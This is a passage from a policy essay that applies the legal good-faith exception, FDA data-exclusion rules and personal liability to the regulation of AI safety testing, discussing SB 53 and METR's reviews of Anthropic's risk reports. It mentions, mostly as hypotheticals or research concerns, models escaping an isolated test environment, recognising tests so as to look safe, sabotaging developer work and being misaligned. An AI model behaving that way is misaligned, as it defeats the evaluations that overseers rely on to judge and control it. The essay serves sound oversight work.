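In 44 of the 147 cases (29.9%), the judge never decided whether the search was legal. A judge can reason that the evidence is admissible either way and stop there. Federal appeals courts did this in more than half of the cases where they applied the exception, compared with about a fifth for trial courts. Appeals courts set precedents that other judges must follow, so when they leave the question undecided, police and defendants lack guidance. Police can then use the same method again and rely on the same excuse.

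The good-faith exception has its largest measured effect after the Supreme Court changes the law. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain records of where a person's mobile phone has been. An earlier study by Tokson identified 399 cases in the next 33 months in which lower courts substantively applied *Carpenter*. Courts decided 155 of them (38.8%) under the good-faith exception. Most of those 155 involved location records that police had obtained without a warrant before the ruling.

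All these figures count court decisions, so they do not measure police conduct. An increase could mean that police made more illegal searches, that prosecutors raised the exception more often, or that judges found it a convenient way to decide a case. The 147 cases include some in which the judge found the search lawful and added that the exception would have covered it anyway, so the number of illegal searches among them is lower. The count also leaves out searches that found nothing and defendants who never filed a motion because they expected to lose. The rate after *Carpenter* is high partly because any ruling that changes the law leaves a backlog of searches made before the change.

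### Does the exception reward moving first?

Tokson and Gentithes argue that the good-faith exception encourages police to use new surveillance methods quickly, before courts can prohibit them. Suppose a new tracking method would help a police department win 50 convictions a year, and the Supreme Court takes four years to rule that it requires a warrant. Under the exception, a department that started immediately without warrants would keep all 200 convictions, while one that waited for the ruling would have none of them. Without the exception, the first department would risk losing the evidence in every case still open when the Court ruled.

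Mobile phone records fit this pattern. Police obtained many of them under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which lets investigators get a court order for certain customer records on weaker grounds than a warrant requires. Congress wrote the Act mainly with email records in mind and did not mention phone location. In most of the *Carpenter* cases that courts resolved through the good-faith exception, no federal appeals court in the area had approved the practice, so police were relying on a broad reading of an old law.

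Car tracking is similar. In the 1980s the Supreme Court let police follow suspects with radio beepers, which required an officer with a receiver to stay nearby. Police later attached GPS trackers to cars without a warrant, and in 2012 the Court held that this was a search. Eight federal appeals courts still admitted GPS evidence gathered before that ruling, reasoning that officers could reasonably have thought the beeper decisions also covered GPS trackers.

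Courts can take so long to rule on an investigative method that it is no longer in use by the time they do. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) describes a case about the robbery of a Virginia credit union in May 2019. Police obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union. The trial judge found the warrant unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because police had acted in good faith. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that obtaining the location data was a search. It left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid and declined to address good faith.

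Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that the decision would not change the outcome, and NC Criminal Law also expects the good-faith exception to keep the evidence admissible. By then, Google had stopped storing users' location histories on its own servers, so police could no longer repeat the search there. The ruling still matters for requests to other companies that hold location data. Because the police in this case asked a judge first, it is a better example of slow courts than of reckless officers.

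The evidence that police respond to this incentive is thin. Tokson and Gentithes found no rulings in July 2015 that relied on a statute, eleven in July 2018 and four in July 2021, and they think the increase may reflect more aggressive policing. But the Court decided *Carpenter* nine days before July 2018 began, so some of the increase may have come from judges dealing with searches that had just become illegal. They also acknowledge that investigators rarely try to read stored messages without a warrant, although the same 1986 law arguably allows it for some messages and the Justice Department has taken that view in its manual. Investigators probably expect courts to rule against them and don't want to set a bad precedent. Police therefore seem to consider more than whether they can keep the evidence in a particular case.

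### The argument for excusing reasonable mistakes

The Supreme Court defends the exception by arguing that a penalty cannot deter someone who had no reason to think he was doing anything wrong. The officers in *Davis* followed the law as the courts had stated it, and punishing them would not have taught them to do anything differently. The Court said that excluding the evidence in such a case would discourage only "conscientious police work". Exclusion would also keep out evidence that is usually reliable and let some guilty defendants go free.

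The Court's argument is persuasive when a court or legislature has specifically approved what the officer did. It is weaker when the officer, or the department's lawyers, stretched an old rule to cover something new. They could have foreseen that a court might disagree, and the threat of losing the evidence might have persuaded them to get a warrant. The argument also focuses on the officer at the scene, although exclusion seems to affect departments more than individuals. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg similarly argued in her *Herring* dissent that, although the officer could not have known the record was wrong, the threat of exclusion would give the police a reason to keep their records accurate.

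Tokson and Gentithes propose limiting the exception for reliance on statutes and precedents to those that directly address the practice. The officers in *Davis* would still qualify, as would those in *Krull*, since the Illinois statute specifically authorised the inspections. Police who used a 1986 email law to track phones would not. The exception would then excuse people who obeyed a clear rule but not those who took a chance on an unclear one.

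The proposal would sometimes discourage police from using a method that courts would later have approved. This drawback seems acceptable where officers can ask for a warrant. Most uses of the exception would also continue, since statutes and precedents accounted for only 27 of the 147 cases, or 18%.

### What SB 53 excuses

SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a good-faith exception. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* exempts a false statement if the developer believed it and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". The same exception covers what a large developer says about following its own safety framework.

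SB 53 excuses a developer's false statement only if its staff sincerely believed the statement and had a reasonable basis for it. This is stricter than *Herring*, which excuses a single careless mistake by police.

The allowance for good-faith mistakes covers only what a developer says. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* makes no good-faith exception for a developer that breaks its own framework. A company that accidentally skips a promised test can therefore owe a fine, though a court might treat the mistake as less severe and set a lower fine.

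Legislators added the allowance late in the bill's progress, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). It was one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

There is a reasonable argument for excusing good-faith mistakes. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader worried that penalties for misleading statements would lead companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. A developer that could owe $1 million for an honest estimate that proved wrong would have good reason to publish fewer estimates. Excusing good-faith mistakes reduces that danger without protecting careless claims.

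Excusing a developer's mistakes is also harder to justify than excusing a police officer's. The officer in *Leon* relied on a magistrate who had no stake in the case, whereas a developer usually relies on a test protocol that it chose and that affects its launch date. A developer has specialists and usually weeks to decide, while an officer may have only minutes.

Evidence from an illegal search also differs from the results of a defective safety test. Heroin found in an illegal search is still heroin, so admitting it helps a court reach an accurate verdict, whereas a score from a defective test may be wrong. Good faith can be a reason to spare the developer a fine, but it doesn't make the score more accurate.

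### An outdated test protocol

Suppose a developer's framework measures hacking ability by giving a model one attempt at each of several separate tasks. This protocol worked well for earlier models, which answered one request at a time. The new model runs as a team of hundreds of agents that share notes and work for days. The developer follows the protocol exactly, and the model solves 20% of the tasks, below the 40% threshold. The developer reports this result in the system card as below the threshold and releases the model. Ten weeks later, an outside group lets the agents work together, and they solve 55% of the tasks.

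Whether the developer has an excuse depends on what it knew, what it should have known, and which of these the rule takes into account:

| Circumstances | Judged by sincere belief | Judged by reasonableness | Judged by whether the fault recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had yet found that the protocol fails for teams of agents | Excused | Excused | Excused |
| Researchers had published a clear warning, but the developer's staff missed it | Excused | Not excused | Excused the first time |
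| Staff read the warning and used the protocol anyway to meet the launch date | Not excused, if investigators can prove what staff knew | Not excused | Excused the first time |
| The developer uses the same protocol for its next model after the outside group's result, still believing that it works | Excused | Not excused | Not excused |

Sincere belief is the worst of these standards for deterrence. It rewards a developer for not reading the research and for discouraging staff from writing memos that question the protocol. Investigators would also need to prove what people thought, which is difficult even with access to company records.

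A reasonableness standard gives the developer a reason to keep up with the field. An investigator can compare the developer's evaluation protocol with published research and other developers' practice as they stood on the release date, without establishing anyone's motives. The standard is hard to apply because evaluators disagree about methods and the research changes within months. If reviewers judge the developer by what was learned only later, they will punish honest errors, and developers may respond by testing or publishing less. A developer could protect itself by recording before launch why it thought the protocol suited the new model and what the protocol might miss.

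A standard that considers only whether a fault recurs is easy to apply and leaves room for experiment, but it allows every developer at least one serious mistake. It even excuses the deliberate shortcut in the third row of the table. That is hard to accept when one release could cause great harm. The standard also works slowly, since a developer might not release another model of the same kind for months. Recurrence is more useful as a supplement, as in *Herring*, where repeated negligence can lead to exclusion even if each mistake on its own would not.

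Under SB 53, the statement in the system card would fall under the reasonableness standard, so the developer could be liable in all but the first row if a court found the statement materially false or misleading. But running the outdated protocol would not by itself violate the developer's framework, because the framework called for that test. The statute requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and to describe what triggers an update. If this developer had named a new kind of model as a trigger and then ignored that trigger, it would have broken its own rules. If it had promised only the annual review, it might have complied for most of a year while running a test that no longer measured anything useful.

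The proposal to treat reliance on authority as good faith only when the authority addresses the specific practice would help here. A developer could claim to have relied on a protocol in good faith only if someone had designed or checked it for the kind of model being tested. For a new kind of model, such a protocol might not exist. The developer could still qualify for leniency by disclosing this in the system card and running the best additional checks available, because readers would then know how little the score meant.

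A regulator should also decide whether the protocol was adequate before it excuses the developer. Judges skipped the equivalent step in 29.9% of the good-faith cases. If a regulator skips it, the next company can use the same protocol and offer the same excuse. The regulator can forgive the first mistake and still put every other developer on notice by first announcing that the protocol fails for teams of agents, and then deciding that this developer couldn't reasonably have known.

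## Would refusing flawed safety evidence make developers test properly?

Refusing to count flawed evidence gives developers a reason to test properly only if they need approval to release a model and have to show that it is safe. Few releases of frontier models meet both conditions today. American drug companies have worked under both for decades, and their regulator's rules show in some detail how excluding evidence could work for AI. It is much less clear whether those rules have made drug companies test more honestly.

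### Where exclusion would matter

Throwing out a developer's main safety test stops the launch if the model must stay off the market until the developer proves it safe, but changes nothing if the developer may release the model unless someone proves it dangerous.

The essay *Shifting the burden of proof* argues that developers should have to prove safety. It criticises letting companies deploy a model as long as outside testers find nothing wrong with it. Those testers usually have less money, expertise and access than the developer, and they may have no test that would detect the danger. A drug company, by contrast, has to do the research itself and wait for the government to review it before selling the drug.

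Developers usually approve their own frontier models for release. A developer could commit in its safety framework to release a model only if it has valid test results, and to have its reviewers disregard any test that broke the rules. California could then enforce these commitments under SB 53.

Companies have little reason to bind themselves this way, and Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a dispute over the third version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised it for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Without such a commitment, a company that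 finds its own safety evidence inadequate can still go ahead.

A government department that buys a model can demand test results and refuse to sign without them. It can put testing rules in the contract, which is much easier than passing a law. But if the department refuses, the developer loses only that sale, so the threat matters mainly to developers that depend on government contracts.

Some AI products already need official permission. In the United States, a company must get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software that diagnoses or treats disease, unless the software is a lower-risk kind. If the FDA rejects the company's evidence, the company can't market the product for that use. But the review covers the medical use, and wouldn't normally include checking whether the underlying model could help someone break into a hospital's network.

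Excluding flawed evidence has no role under laws that only require publication. SB 53 and New York's law do not require anyone to find a developer's risk summary convincing, and the outside auditors in Illinois will not decide whether a model may launch.

Legislators in those states would have to create an approval requirement before regulators could use exclusion. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed one called "release gate regulation". A regulator would use independent tests to decide whether a high-risk model could be deployed. If the tests didn't show that the model and its safeguards were acceptably safe, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. These options would make exclusion easier to use, because a regulator that could only approve or refuse might hesitate to exclude a test when doing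 so would keep the product off the market.

### How an approval differs from a trial

When a judge excludes illegally obtained evidence, the officer who made the search loses very little. A developer that breaks a testing rule bears the loss itself, because it is the one seeking approval. Exclusion should therefore influence a developer more than it influences a police officer. An engineer who skipped a test may not suffer personally when the launch is delayed, but managers will, and they can change training and procedures. The exclusionary rule also seems to have worked best on organisations.

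Flawed evidence is less likely to be challenged in an approval than in a criminal trial. A defendant facing prison has a strong reason to expose an illegal search, and usually has a lawyer to help. In an approval, the developer submits the evidence and doesn't want to point out its flaws. The people whom a dangerous model might harm aren't involved and may never hear of the test, so excluding flawed evidence depends on how carefully the approver checks it.

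Developers can also usually repeat an excluded test within days or weeks, whereas police can rarely find the same heroin again by lawful means once a court has excluded it. This makes exclusion less wasteful, and may make approvers readier to use it than a judge who knows that a guilty defendant will go free. But redoing a test properly takes no more effort than doing it properly the first time, so exclusion deters developers only when it has some further consequence, such as a wait for the approver's attention or the loss of later work that relied on the test.

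### How the FDA rejects laboratory studies

The FDA relies mostly on evidence from the drug company when it decides whether a drug may be sold. Much of the early safety evidence comes from laboratory and animal studies, many of them done by contractors. In the 1970s the agency discovered careless and fabricated studies at several laboratories, including Industrial Bio-Test, then one of the largest in the country. In December 1978 it issued rules on good laboratory practice, known as Part 58, which cover how laboratories plan, supervise and record their studies.

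The provisions in the FDA's *Disqualification* give the agency two ways to exclude work that breaks these rules. It can refuse to consider a single study, and it then needs to find only that the laboratory did not follow the rules. It can also disqualify the whole laboratory, but for that it must find that:

- the laboratory broke at least one rule;
- the breach damaged the validity of its studies;
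- milder measures, such as a warning or the rejection of individual studies, have not secured compliance or probably would not.

The laboratory can have a hearing before the agency decides.

Disqualification also affects studies that the laboratory has already finished. The FDA may review any application that relied on one, even for a drug it has already approved, to decide whether the study was essential to the decision. It may presume that the study is unacceptable unless the drug company shows that the laboratory's failings did not affect it. If the company can't, the FDA stops counting the study and may treat the gap as grounds for withdrawing approval. Studies that the laboratory begins after disqualification do not count unless the FDA reinstates it, for which the laboratory has to describe its corrective actions in writing and may have to pass an inspection.

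These rules mainly serve to keep unreliable data out of decisions, but they also create incentives. A disqualified laboratory can expect to lose most of its customers. A drug company has a reason to choose a careful laboratory, because it could lose an approved product years later if it chose a bad one. If the company drops a laboratory partway through a study for a submitted application, it must tell the FDA why within 15 working days, so it can't quietly dismiss one that produces unwelcome results.

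AI developers do most of their testing themselves, so disqualifying the laboratory would mean disqualifying the developer's own evaluation team. The developer would then need outside tests until it had corrected the problem. That would be a much heavier penalty than repeating one test, especially while few outside groups can do the work.

### The generic drug scandal and Ranbaxy

In the late 1980s, investigators found that some makers of generic drugs had bribed FDA staff. Others had tested the brand-name drug and submitted the results as their own product's. The FDA responded in 1991 with what became known as the Application Integrity Policy, under which it can refuse evidence from the company seeking approval.

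If the FDA finds that a company's fraud, false statements or bribery raise significant questions about its data, the agency can stop its scientific review of the company's pending applications until it has established which data are reliable. The FDA expects the company to cooperate with the investigation, remove the people involved from any authority over FDA matters, hire an outside consultant to look for further wrongdoing, and commit in writing to a plan to correct the problems. A company that falsifies one result therefore risks more than having to repeat one test. It may have to wait while the agency checks many other results, and in the generic drug business the first company to win approval can earn far more than those that follow.

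The FDA used the policy against the Indian company Ranbaxy in February 2009. It said that Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib had falsified data in approved and pending applications, and it stopped reviewing applications that relied on the plant's data. Ranbaxy had reported that some stability tests, which check whether a drug keeps its strength on the shelf, took place months apart when staff had done them on the same day or within a few days. The FDA said at the time that it had no evidence that drugs already on sale failed their quality specifications. It excluded the data because it could no longer trust them, and it did not have to show that the falsification had concealed a dangerous drug.

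Ranbaxy accepted a court-supervised settlement in 2012, and its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges in 2013. The company agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. In January 2014, nearly five years after the FDA invoked the policy, its inspectors found that staff at another Ranbaxy plant, in Toansa, were retesting failed materials until they got acceptable results.

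This suggests that exclusion at one plant did not reform the whole company. The policy may still have deterred other companies, which could see what the delay and the penalties had cost Ranbaxy, but direct evidence of such an effect is hard to find. Even if the industry's conduct had clearly improved, it would be difficult to credit exclusion, because Congress also passed a law in 1992 that lets the FDA ban companies and individuals convicted of certain crimes from the drug approval process, and prosecutors brought criminal cases in the same years. As with illegal police searches, nobody can count the false results that the FDA never discovered.

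### Evidence of danger should still count

Under section 58.210 of its rules (eCFR, *Actions upon disqualification*, 1978), the FDA excludes an unacceptable study only from consideration "in support of the application". The drug company must still submit the results if any other regulation requires it, so the FDA can learn of a toxic reaction even from a study too unreliable to help the company.

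AI approvals could follow a one-way rule based on the same distinction. The approver would disregard flawed evidence that a model is safe but count evidence that it is dangerous, however anyone obtained it. That evidence could come from a badly run test, a leaked memo or a rival company's experiment. If someone broke the law to get it, a court could punish that person separately.

Barnett and Thiergart come close to this position. They want developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as the assumption that the proxy tasks are a good measure of the real danger. They think developers who can't justify the assumptions should probably still run the evaluations, but shouldn't use the results to argue that a model is safe.

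It makes sense to treat success and failure on a flawed test differently. If a model breaks into a computer during a badly run test, the test still shows that it can. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, it may have refused, or the evaluators may have given it poor tools. A low score from a weak test is therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate of the model's ability.

A rule that excluded all flawed evidence would also be easy to abuse. A developer that expected a bad result could break a minor testing rule on purpose, then ask the approver to disregard the result if it was alarming. Under the one-way rule, the breach could only hurt the developer's case.

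Flawed tests can also exaggerate danger. An evaluator might accidentally give the model the answers, or count a harmless reply as a dangerous one. The approver should therefore treat a worrying result from a flawed test as a reason to investigate, and let the developer respond with a better test. A false alarm would usually waste some time and money, which is less serious than the risk of releasing a dangerous model to millions of people because a test wrongly suggested it was safe.

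The rule could create a serious problem by discouraging testing if developers could get approval without it, since a flawed test could harm a developer but never help it. Where a developer has to prove safety, it would have no evidence to give the approver if it avoided testing. It could still skip extra tests once it had met the minimum, so the approver would need to keep the minimum high.

### Writing the rule

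Approvers should probably exclude a flawed test if the defect could have changed the result, unless the developer shows that it didn't. Such defects include testing a different version of the model from the one awaiting approval, leaving refusals on in a test of what the model is able to do, and reporting only the best of several runs. The developer is better placed than the approver to settle the question because it has the records and can rerun the test. Excluding every test that broke any rule would be simpler, but it would throw out good work over a missing signature. Excluding only deliberate breaches would require proof of intent, and it would admit scores that honest mistakes had spoiled just as badly.

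The rule must also deal with later results that build on the flawed test. Under the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine, American courts exclude evidence that police found by following up an illegal search. A developer might decide from a capability test that a model needs only light safeguards, then test whether those safeguards work as designed. If the approver rejects the capability test, the decision to use light safeguards is no longer justified, but the safeguard test may still show accurately how often the model refuses dangerous requests. The approver should check whether each result would still be valid without the flawed one, much as the FDA asks whether a study was essential to an approval.

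Someone other than the team that wants to launch should decide whether to accept the safety evidence. Inside a company, that could be a safety committee with the power to block a release, though most frameworks leave it unclear who holds that power. A regulator would be more independent but would need staff who understand the tests. An outside evaluator could judge the evidence and leave the final decision to the regulator.

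A developer should be able to fix the defect, usually by repeating the test properly, because permanent exclusion would punish it long after it had produced good evidence. After a careless or deliberate breach, the approver could also require someone outside the company to run the repeat test, and could check a sample of the same team's other tests. These steps would improve the evidence and make a breach more expensive than compliance.

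### A test of the wrong version

Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test the version it intends to release. The developer gives a model 200 hacking tasks with the safeguards off, and the model solves 56 of them, or 28%. The threshold for stronger safeguards is 40%. The developer then trains the model for three more weeks and applies for approval to release the new version with light safeguards, relying on the old score.

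The application also contains a test of how often the new version refuses dangerous requests. An outside evaluator reports that the old version once escaped from the isolated environment in which it ran. Under the one-way rule, the approver would treat the evidence like this:

| Evidence | Counts towards safety? | Counts as a sign of danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Old version solved 28% of hacking tasks | No, because further training may have raised the score | Yes, as a rough minimum for the new version |
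| Developer's conclusion that light safeguards are enough | No, because it depends on the old score | Not applicable |
| New version refuses 99% of dangerous requests | Yes | The 1% it answers may matter |
| Old version escaped its isolated environment | Not applicable | Yes, until the developer shows that it has dealt with the problem |

The developer might try to save time by giving the new version only 50 of the 200 tasks. It solves 18, or 36%, which is below the 40% threshold. But with so few tasks, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be above 40%. The approver asks for the full set, and the new version solves 62 of the 200 tasks, or 31%, with a margin of about 6 points. The approver can count this result because even the top of that range, about 37%, is below the threshold.

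If the full test takes six days and the approver needs four more to review the new application, the developer loses ten days. Testing the right version in the first place would have taken six. The penalty is therefore four days, and it applies only if someone notices the mismatch. That may be enough to prevent carelessness, but a developer with a one-in-four chance of being caught would lose only two and a half days on average by ignoring the rule, compared with six by following it.

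If the developer changed only the safeguards, however, the old hacking score would remain valid because that test was run with the safeguards off, but the results of any earlier refusal test would not. The two variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested differed only in their safeguards. An approver therefore needs to know what changed between versions.

### How METR discounted Anthropic's evidence

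Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it uses its own evidence to argue that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several parts of them. These reviews show how excluding flawed evidence might work, but while METR can say that the evidence is poor, it can't stop Anthropic from relying on it.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. Five employees initially chose a higher answer, but after following up with them, Anthropic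 reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with this survey. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Employees read in the survey that ruling out the dangerous capability would be helpful, which may have encouraged them to play it down. Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers could also have skewed the results, although METR had no reason to think the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no.

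METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the fact that no one had credibly reported such automation after months of public use. It would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone.

An approver applying the one-way rule in February would have rejected the survey as proof of safety but treated the five higher answers as a warning. The model was only then being released, so the approver couldn't have known what months of public use would show, and would have needed METR's tests, or similar ones, before the launch. METR's review didn't appear until May. The delay might have proved unnecessary, since the model doesn't seem to have been dangerous in this way, but nobody could have known that from the survey.

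METR's review of the next report, in October 2026, reached a similar split verdict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, made eight main claims in its case on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend), including that Anthropic was very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the overall risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

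If an approver rejected the weaker evidence and only a model's limited ability remained as evidence of safety, the case for safety would weaken as models became more capable. A developer that wanted approval for its next model would have to improve its safeguards or its tests for misalignment. METR's review gave Anthropic a reason to make these improvements, but Anthropic could keep deploying its models whether or not it did.

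The review was fairly lightweight, and METR based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither. Amodei had promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, but METR had taken on this review under the older terms.

METR had more access for two documents it published on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help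 other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but because of the redactions, other readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. An official approver could examine such evidence in private, as the FDA does with trade secrets.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges is right about formal power but too dismissive of the reviews. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, so criticism can improve what a company publishes, though a correction is a much smaller consequence than a postponed launch.

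### Lost information and formalism

Excluding a flawed test can waste information. A score of 28% on an earlier version is some evidence about the current one, and a careful reader would give it some weight. METR, for example, discounts Anthropic's evidence and combines it with its own. An impartial expert making a single decision would probably be more accurate if they discounted flawed evidence than if they excluded it.

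Giving flawed evidence less weight deters corner-cutting less than excluding it does. If a sloppy test costs a fifth as much as a good one and approvers give it half the weight, developers have a reason to run several sloppy tests. Approvers might then accept these as a substitute for one good test, even if they all share the same flaw. Exclusion removes that incentive. It also protects against an approver who wants the launch to go ahead and gives bad evidence more weight than it deserves, a particular danger when the approver is the developer.

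The one-way rule limits the loss of information because the approver still sees everything and is only barred from basing an approval on the flawed result. If a test can't be repeated, perhaps because it involved a rare group of experts, the approver could let the developer submit other evidence that the result was sound, as the FDA does.

A stricter rule could still encourage formalism: developers would spend their effort on perfecting paperwork, and approvers would reject sound results over small mistakes. The FDA's rules allow this to some extent, because the agency can refuse an individual study for a breach without finding that the breach affected the study's validity. An AI regulator could avoid this by excluding only tests with defects that might have changed the result. Developers would dispute which defects those were, and large developers could afford longer disputes than small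 ones.

### Testing without settled standards

The most serious difficulty is that there is no standard for these tests, so an approver can't easily reject one as inadequate. Stelling and colleagues scored safety frameworks and found that a company that copied every rival's best practice would reach 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. They also noted that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53.

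Developers acknowledge the gaps. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes where each of its methods falls short. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR had raised a similar doubt about Anthropic's alignment tests in March, when it reviewed a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work (METR, 2026).

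A very strict approver might therefore have to exclude nearly all the evidence. Barnett and Thiergart write that it is currently unclear how anyone could justify the assumption that evaluators have drawn out everything a model can do on its own. They accept that regulators should therefore halt development when developers can't justify their assumptions. Others would see that as effectively a ban on frontier AI. Whichever view is right, a legislature should decide openly whether to require such a halt, rather than leave the decision to a dispute over one test.

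An AI regulator could start more modestly, with rules like the FDA's for good laboratory practice. These require a written plan, proper records, and a quality unit separate from the staff who run the study, but they don't specify which experiment proves that a drug is safe. The AI regulator could exclude a test if the developer can't show which version of the model it tested, wrote the pass mark after seeing the score, or failed to report some of the runs. Evaluators can agree that these are defects even if they disagree about how to measure deception.

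Rules of this kind would catch many of the shortcuts that developers have the strongest reason to take, but not a bad method that a developer follows carefully and documents in full. For example, if a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the result will be wrong even though the records are in order.

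## Does holding individuals personally liable work?

Personal liability can change people's behavior when the penalty reaches whoever made the decision, but often it does not. Americans regularly sue police officers for violating their rights, but the officers almost never pay. Company executives have sometimes paid fines or gone to prison, but there is little good evidence on how much this deters others. The AI safety laws that American states have passed so far fine companies and impose no penalties on individuals.

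The argument for also holding individuals liable is that fines and delays penalize the company, but the manager who skipped a test to launch early may keep the bonus.

### Who would bear it

Personal liability takes several forms, and each would tend to fall on different people in an AI company:

| Form | What someone has to show | Who would probably bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Civil damages | The person's fault caused a loss | The chief executive, since claimants look for someone with authority and money |
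| Personal fine | The person broke a duty that a regulator enforces | The manager who approves releases, if the law gives that manager a duty |
| Professional ban | The person is unfit for the post | The manager or chief executive; evaluators need no licence that a regulator could take away |
| Prosecution for a false statement | The person knew that the statement was false | Whoever signed it, which could be an evaluator for a test report |
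| Prosecution for failing to prevent a breach | The person had the power to prevent it and did not | The chief executive, or a manager who could have stopped the release |

Evaluators usually know the most about a test's defects but can't delay the launch, while the chief executive, who can, may never hear of them. A rule that holds people liable only for defects they knew about therefore tends to punish evaluators and gives executives a reason not to ask.

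### Why police officers rarely pay

Qualified immunity protects American officials from damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. To decide whether it was, courts usually look for an earlier decision on similar facts. According to SCOTUSblog, the Supreme Court has defended the doctrine partly by arguing that the threat of lawsuits would otherwise keep talented people out of public service.

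*Police Indemnification* (Schwartz, 2014) examined whether American police officers personally pay when people win or settle civil rights cases against them. The study used public records and interviews to cover 44 of the country's largest police agencies and 37 small and mid-sized ones. It found that governments paid about 99.98% of the money plaintiffs received.

In large police agencies, officers paid $171,300 of the $735 million that claimants received in 9,225 cases between 2006 and 2011, according to The Week's *Police don't pay damages in civil rights cases*. Only 38 to 40 officers paid anything, and few paid more than $5,000, according to Route Fifty's *When Cops Violate Civil Rights, It's City Taxpayers Who Pay* (2014). Most of the officers' payments came from New York, where the median was $2,125. The one New York officer who paid a settlement in full was off duty when his dog attacked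 someone. Employers often paid for officers even where a law or policy prohibited it.

These figures weaken the argument for qualified immunity, because officers who don't pay have little to fear from a lawsuit. They don't show whether personal payments would deter misconduct, since there were too few payments to study.

Indemnification can still leave some deterrence if the employer that pays also controls the employee. A reviewer of Schwartz's article, writing in the online law journal Jotwell, points out that a police chief is likely to act against a reckless officer if the chief's budget suffers, and much less likely to if it doesn't. An AI company that pays a manager's damages loses its own money and can dismiss the manager. But if the company wanted the early launch, it may treat the payment as a cost of launching early.

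### Colorado's cap

The Colorado General Assembly's *SB20-217*, a 2020 police reform law, tried to make officers personally pay part of some judgments. It lets people sue officers for violating the state constitution and removes qualified immunity as a defence to those suits. The employer must normally indemnify the officer. But if the employer decides that the officer did not act in good faith and with a reasonable belief that the action was lawful, the officer owes 5% of the judgment or $25,000, whichever is less. The employer pays that share too if the officer can't.

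An officer would owe $10,000 on a judgment of $200,000, and would reach the $25,000 cap at $500,000. An officer found liable for excessive force in court can also lose the certificate needed to work for any local police force in the state, according to The Marshall Project's *Colorado Tries New Way to Punish Rogue Cops* (2020). For many officers, losing the certificate would cost far more than $25,000.

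The rule is weak because the employer decides whether the officer pays. A city that finds bad faith saves at most $25,000 and may damage relations with its whole police force. In July 2020 the council of Greenwood Village, a Denver suburb, resolved never to find that its officers had acted in bad faith. Legislators responded the next year by barring employers from deciding this in advance.

According to Police Magazine's *Hundreds of Colorado Officers Retire or Resign Following Police Reform Bill* (2020), more than 200 Colorado officers resigned or retired in the law's first two months, but there was no clear link to the law. That summer's protests and the pandemic could also explain the departures. In December, CIRSA's *Regional Impacts to Law Enforcement SB20 217 Use of Force Bill* (2020) reported that officers were worried about their greater liability. It is harder to establish whether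 liability reduced misconduct, because the same law also introduced body cameras and new limits on force.

### Executives who sign the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to sign a statement certifying that, as far as they know, each annual and quarterly report contains no material falsehood. They also accept responsibility for the controls used to produce the report. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the offence was wilful.

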